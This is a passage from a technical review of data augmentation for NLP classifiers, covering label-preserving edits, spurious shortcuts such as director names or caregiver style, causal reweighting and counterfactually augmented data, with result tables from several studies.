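Gupta and colleagues also found that some pairings of training and test datasets were much harder than others. Several sentiment and NLI pairings had become too easy, with models scoring above 90% in distribution and about as well out of distribution. None of the reading comprehension pairings was that easy, and some NLI pairings were still hard. Among 19 models trained on SNLI, even the one with the smallest drop on a second NLI dataset, DNLI, fell from 91.2% to 60.4%. Improved OOD accuracy on the easy pairings is weak evidence for an augmentation method, because there was hardly any room for improvement.

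### The older results today

Changing the model now matters even more than it did in 2020. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 instructions but no training examples, and it scored 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on SemEval, 27 and 18 points above the fine-tuned T5. T5 was still five points better on Amazon reviews and 14 points better on WANLI. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models are much stronger.

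It is also unclear what counts as unfamiliar data for a large language model. Yuan and colleagues point out that the model's pretraining text may have included the test sets, and that only data newer than the model are certain to be new to it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is therefore harder to test in a large language model than in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

Small fine-tuned models are still common where labels are plentiful or running costs matter, and newer evidence on them mostly agrees with the old. In *Is linguistically-motivated data augmentation worth it?*, Groshan, Ginn and Palmer (2025) fine-tuned more than 3,000 copies of ByT5, a small pretrained model that processes text byte by byte, for translation and grammatical annotation in two endangered languages, Uspanteko and Arapaho. They used the same number of training steps in every condition, which removes the advantage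 of extra training, and trained on the edited sentences before the originals.

The first author spent nearly 200 hours studying the two grammars to design edits that produced valid sentences. Most edits, valid or not, lowered scores slightly. Only inserting a random word at the start of the sentence, which often makes it ungrammatical, helped consistently. Inserting a conjunction or adverb there, which is generally grammatical in Uspanteko, helped in most cases. Groshan and colleagues concluded that grammatical edits can bring small benefits over random ones, but that valid sentences of an unusual kind make the model worse. This fits the theory that augmented text should be typical as well as correct. Classification may behave differently, because an edit to a translation example has to make matching changes to both sentences.

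For large language models, much of the work has moved from rewording examples to improving them. In *LM-mixup*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to merge several poor instruction examples on one topic into a single good one. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, a mixture of merged examples and the best originals, matched or beat fine-tuning on all 300,000. The result depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote much of the 144,000-example dataset used to train the merging model. Because the originals in the mixture were the high-quality ones, the result supports careful data selection as much as augmentation.

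SSMBA has had less scrutiny than EDA. Neither BOSS nor GLUE-X tested it, so the evidence for its lead comes mainly from its designers' own experiments.

### Costs and effects by method

The costs in the table are for the same batch of texts at 2024 prices, and those given in dollars come from Cegin and colleagues. The effects of EDA, BERT replacement, back-translation and SSMBA are the lowest and highest percentage-point changes in the four columns of Ng and colleagues' comparison. The effects of synonym replacement come from Kesgin and Amasyali's four datasets, and those of GPT-3.5 come from Piedboeuf and Langlais's averages with 10 and 20 examples. Because the models and data differ between studies, only the four methods from Ng and colleagues are directly comparable.

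| Method | Cost | Risk of a wrong label | Variety | In-distribution effect | OOD effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | Almost nothing | Low for topics, higher for NLI | Low | −2.2 to +0.3 | Not tested alone |
| EDA | Almost nothing | Moderate; high for NLI | Low | −2.6 to +3.1 | −2.6 to −0.3 |
| BERT replacement | $0.30 | Moderate; higher with few labels to learn from | Low to moderate | −0.1 to +4.1 | −0.3 to +0.4 |
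| Back-translation | $3 | Low for general text, higher for specialist text | Moderate, with many duplicates | −0.1 to +3.3 | −0.9 to +0.4 |
| SSMBA | Probably close to BERT replacement | High without relabelling | High when it changes many words | +0.4 to +5.9 | 0.0 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | $5 | Low | Moderate to high | −0.7 to +0.6 | Not tested |
| New examples by GPT-3.5 | Probably close to paraphrases | Depends on the task | High | +4.9 to +9.6 | Not tested |

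## Why preserving the label is often not enough

Label-preserving edits leave most of a text unchanged, including any cue that a model has learned to use as a shortcut. The shortcut then works as well on the copies as on the originals, so training on the copies does not penalize the model for using it, even if the shortcut fails on data from another source.

### A name that gives away the label

Suppose one director's name appears in 90% of the positive reviews in a set of film reviews and 10% of the negative ones. A rule that labels a review positive if the name appears and negative otherwise is right 90% of the time, even though it ignores what the critics wrote about the films. The correlation between the name and the label is spurious. On a website whose critics dislike the director, the name might appear in 10% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones, and the rule would be right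 only 10% of the time.

Synonym replacement normally leaves names alone, so the rule is also right for 90% of the copies, however many there are. Random deletion lowers this only slightly. If it removes each word with 10% probability, the name stays in 81% of the positive copies and 9% of the negative ones, and the rule is right for 86% of all copies.

Now suppose that the program randomises the name, so that each copy contains it with a probability of one half, whatever the label. The rule is right for only half of the copies. With m copies per review, its accuracy on the whole training set is

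(0.9 + 0.5m) / (m + 1),

which is 70% with one copy and 58% with four. If the critics' opinion words alone predict the label 80% of the time, one copy is enough to make them a better guide than the name. A model can use both, though, and at 58% the name still has some predictive value.

Randomising the name and swapping in a synonym both preserve the label, but an edit helps under a distribution shift only if it varies the same feature of the text as the shift does. The subject–object swaps of Min and colleagues helped on HANS because they changed who did what to whom while keeping the words the same.

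### The argument in causal terms

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) considers texts in which the label is correlated with another attribute. In its main example, the text is a clinical note, the label is the patient's condition, and the attribute is the caregiver who wrote the note. Hospitals often send patients with a given condition to particular caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's style instead of the condition. Such a classifier fails in a hospital with different staff.

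Let X* be the information in the note that is relevant to the condition and does not depend on who wrote it. Feder and colleagues assume that the data follow

P(Y) P(X* | Y) P(C | Y) P(X | X*, C),

and that only P(C | Y), the link between condition and caregiver, differs between hospitals. Their target is the unconfounded distribution, in which C is independent of Y and all caregivers are equally common. The best classifier for this distribution uses only X*. It is equally accurate in every hospital that fits the assumptions, and no other classifier has a better worst case.

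To approximate the target, they want one version of each of the N notes for each of the K caregivers. They then minimise

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ),

where h is the classifier, ℓ is the loss and x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of note i as caregiver c would have written it. In the film example, C has two values, name present and name absent. Including both versions of every review brings the name rule down to exactly 50% with a single copy, whereas a randomised copy leaves it at 70%.

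Reweighting needs no new text. It multiplies each example's loss by P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), so that rare combinations count for more. In the film example, the weight is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, for reviews that fit the pattern and 0.25/0.05, or 5, for those that break it. Each review that breaks the pattern therefore counts nine times as much as one that fits it, and relying so heavily on a small group makes the result unreliable unless there is plenty of data. In simulations by Feder and colleagues, augmentation usually did better, but reweighting overtook augmentation with badly made copies on large training sets, since more data reduces random error but does not correct the copies.

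### Clinical notes in another caregiver's style

Rewriting a clinical note in someone else's style can change its content. If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records their blood pressure, a language model that imitates this caregiver may invent blood pressure readings. Feder and colleagues therefore use medications and laboratory results to find similar patients who had the same caregiver at first but a different one for the discharge summary.

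For their main clinical results, they work with vectors that represent the notes rather than with finished text. To estimate patient i's discharge summary by caregiver c, they take a matched patient j whose summary c did write, and compute

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre),

where "pre" marks an earlier note. This assumes that a change of caregiver has the same effect on similar patients. In another version of the method, a language model rewrites the text itself, with matched texts as examples of the style.

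In one of their illustrations, GPT-4 shortened and simplified an invented, formal discharge summary but dropped the patient's history of hypertension. The copy would have the wrong label for a classifier that has to detect hypertension.

They trained PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on notes from a Boston hospital and tested it on notes from elsewhere. The table gives F1 for finding personal details that remain in notes after names and other identifiers have been removed. "Naive copies" are examples that a language model wrote without matching patients.

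| Training | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.34 | 66.92 |
| With naive copies | 80.39 | 66.52 |
| Reweighted | 79.92 | 70.02 |
| With matched rewrites | 79.73 | 71.88 |

Naive copies gave the best score on familiar data and the worst on unfamiliar data, although the drop on unfamiliar data is small enough to be noise. On a second task, predicting clinical conditions, matched rewrites raised precision on unfamiliar data by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. Naive copies also helped there, but less than reweighting and three other methods designed for unfamiliar data.

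Feder and colleagues also classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. In one version of the data, they created a correlation of 0.72 between the rating and whether the review mentioned food, then changed this correlation in the test data. They used GPT-4 to rewrite reviews in the style of other reviews, chosen in three ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Style taken from | Texts added | Ordinary data | Data with the changed link |
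|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0 | 85 | 64 |
| A random review | 1,000 | 80 | 62 |
| A review with the same ratings | 926 | 84 | 70 |
| A review with similar ratings that differs in mentioning food | 2,537 | 84 | 75 |

Unprincipled rewriting did worse than no augmentation on both tests. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. In a sample prompt, GPT-4 is instructed to give the new review the same ratings as the comparison review, which could turn a positive review into a negative one when the pairs are random. The most successful method also added the most texts, so varying the right attribute may not fully explain its lead.

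### Which shifts does stability protect against?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, connect stability with OOD accuracy. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, such as the genre of a film, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

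Under certain conditions, the best invariant model for the training data is provably also the best invariant model for new data. The main condition is that only the non-causal link between Z and the label changes. Invariance therefore helps against particular shifts. A model that ignores synonym swaps may still depend on the director's name. If it does, its accuracy will fall when the name starts to indicate something else.

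Invariance can also discard useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers then find more helpful. A model that predicts helpfulness while ignoring everything that enthusiasm affects could not use length or detail, even if they predicted helpfulness in every setting.

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when predictions depend on Z, instead of rewording texts. The right penalty depends on how the data arose. A critic's opinion causes the text of a review, so predictions should not depend on genre among films with the same rating. Readers vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so predictions of helpfulness should not depend on sentiment overall, at least if a common cause such as product type links sentiment and helpfulness. With the wrong penalty, one of their BERT classifiers became more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

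### Removing a shortcut without teaching the true feature

Augmentation can fail even when it targets the right shortcut. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) studied this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using sequences of ten numbers. The weak feature, which is easy to detect, is the presence of a 2. The strong feature determines the label and is usually harder to detect. In the hardest version, it is a pair of identical neighbouring numbers. The table shows invented examples, shortened to four numbers.

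| Sequence | Contains a 2 | Contains a pair | Label | Share of initial training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 7 2 9 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Half |
| 7 4 5 9 | No | No | 0 | Half |
| 7 4 2 9 | Yes | No | 0 | None |
| 7 7 5 9 | No | Yes | 1 | None |

A network can label all the initial training data correctly by checking whether each sequence contains a 2. Jha and colleagues added counterexamples of the two missing types to 200,000 initial sequences. They used ten amounts of each type, from 0 to 100,000, and trained an LSTM on every combination of amounts.

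Small numbers of counterexamples often hurt performance. With up to about 2,000 sequences that had the strong feature but no 2, accuracy on such sequences rose, but accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. The network had apparently begun to answer 1 when there was no 2, which is still a rule based on the 2. Accuracy on all four types rose together only with more counterexamples.

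With the hardest feature, the network could stop using the shortcut without learning what should replace it. When half of the training sequences containing a 2 had no pair, the network no longer relied much on the 2, but it relied on the pair much less than it should have. It did better only if the training data also included many sequences with a pair and no 2.

In NLI, a template can easily produce counterexamples that share their words but are not entailments, but counterexamples that are entailments with no shared words usually need a human writer. A project that adds and tests on only the easy type will overstate its success, as Jha and colleagues warn. BERT's lower accuracy on entailed HANS pairs after the subject–object swaps may be an example of this problem.

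The LSTM had no pretraining, and real texts contain many features of both types. Pretraining may make some of the true features easier to detect, which should make counterexamples more effective.

### Edits that change the label on purpose

Randomising an attribute requires knowing which attribute causes the problem. Counterfactual augmentation avoids this by changing the label and only the text that must change with it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 stars out of 10.

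If the workers don't change the director's name, the name rule is right for 90% of the original reviews and 10% of the revised ones, or 50% overall. This works even if nobody notices the name. Similarly, a linear classifier in the experiment had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one, but both words lost their predictive value once the revised reviews were included.

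Kaushik and colleagues then compared 1,707 original reviews plus their revisions with an equal number of original reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a bidirectional LSTM and for BERT.

| Test data | LSTM, originals only | LSTM, with revisions | BERT, originals only | BERT, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
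| Twitter posts | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Revisions raised accuracy on unfamiliar data in 14 of 15 comparisons, across five models and three sources. BERT gained four to five points on this data, much more than the gains from synonym replacement, EDA or back-translation, and lost less than two points on familiar reviews. The main drawback is the labour, since each revision took about five minutes.

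### Models learn the features that people edit

The results for NLI were worse. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* compares RoBERTa models trained on two sets of 8,300 SNLI pairs, one made up entirely of ordinary pairs and the other of 1,700 ordinary pairs and their revisions. The mixed set gave no advantage on MNLI. It did beat the 1,700 ordinary pairs alone, so the revisions helped, but no more than new ordinary pairs did. The mixed set also contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set, because each revision repeats most of its original.

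Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the disappointing results by the narrow range of edits. Suppose the premise is that two children are eating a pizza, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to create a contradiction. The verb distinguishes the two labels, while "two" appears with both. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to check verbs but not numbers, and then miss the contradiction when a hypothesis has three children instead. Edits that remove the director's name as a clue can therefore remove valid clues too.

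They show this mathematically with a linear model. Robust features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while spurious features are unrelated to it in the test data. In training, both are equally informative. Let a be the share of the robust features' squared strength that belongs to the edited features. The error is the average squared difference from an ideal model that uses only robust features. It is 1/6 without augmentation and

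(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with it. Complete edits, with a = 1, give an error of zero, but with a = 0.25 the error is 0.3, nearly twice what it was without augmentation. Edits do harm if a is below one half. The paper puts this threshold at about 0.77, but its own formulas lead to one half.

Joshi and He also sorted real SNLI revisions by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. The table shows percentage accuracy on different types of revision.

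| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and lowered it on the others, as their explanation predicts. But on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on replaced words raised accuracy on every type of edit they tested.

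For a fixed number of NLI examples, more types of edit led to higher accuracy on MNLI. Revised data beat ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples, probably because further revisions added few new types. Revisions also helped less when the model had better pretraining. On MNLI, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Workers' habits can even strengthen a shortcut. Hypotheses with a negation word were more often contradictions in the revised data than in the original data. Accuracy on MNLI pairs that contain such a word but are not contradictions fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

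In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest why sentiment analysis benefits more from this data than natural language inference (NLI) does. Relatively few features determine a review's sentiment, so workers tend to edit most of them, whereas two sentences can contradict each other in many more ways.

### Looser edits and extra constraints

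If narrow edits are the problem, freer rewriting should help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) keeps a film review's main concepts, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained on reviews with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that contains them.

Adding 2,203 such sentences to 8,173 originals before fine-tuning RoBERTa raised average accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp from 87.7% to about 88.5%. The same number of sentences from two automatic methods that make minimal edits gave 86.8% and 87.6%, and human edits gave 88.9%. But rewrites closer to the original worked better than looser ones on Twitter and Amazon.

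The gain is small and may not come only from variety, since the GPT-2 models had also trained on a second set of labelled film reviews. Many labels were also wrong. In a sample of the rewrites that kept more of the original, only about half had changed sentiment. Adding more rewrites kept raising accuracy on edited film reviews, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off, which Howard and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting to film reviews.

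Another option is to keep the narrow edits and change the training. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, add two penalties. One favours features that predict the label in both the original and the revised data, so the originals can preserve clues the workers never edited. The other discourages differences between a text and its revision in the part of the vector that does not affect the prediction. With human revisions, the penalties raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 89.0% to 90.1% for BERT on sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% for RoBERTa on natural language inference.

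### Where label-preserving edits should still help

Small training sets contain accidental shortcuts as well as systematic ones. Suppose a training set has five positive and five negative reviews, and each of 1,000 words has an even chance of appearing in any review. The probability that a given word appears in every review with one label and none with the other is 1 in 512, so about two of the 1,000 words will predict the label perfectly by chance. Random edits to such words weaken these links. With 1,000 reviews, a perfect accidental match is practically impossible, but the link between the director's name and praise would remain. Label-preserving edits should therefore help most when labelled data are scarce, which agrees with the theory that they reduce random error.

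Augmented copies should also help with wording that pretraining has not covered, as Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2020. This could include technical language, new slang and languages with little text online. But the method that makes the copies has to handle such wording, and translation systems not trained on scientific text failed on clinical trial text. There is still little evidence that this works. SSMBA's gain on unfamiliar MNLI genres is encouraging, but the back-translation experiments in Hausa and Fongbe showed no clear benefit.

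The case for augmentation is stronger when test inputs differ from the training data in wording. Training retrievers on rephrased queries helped them handle rephrased test queries, because both the edits and the test varied the wording.
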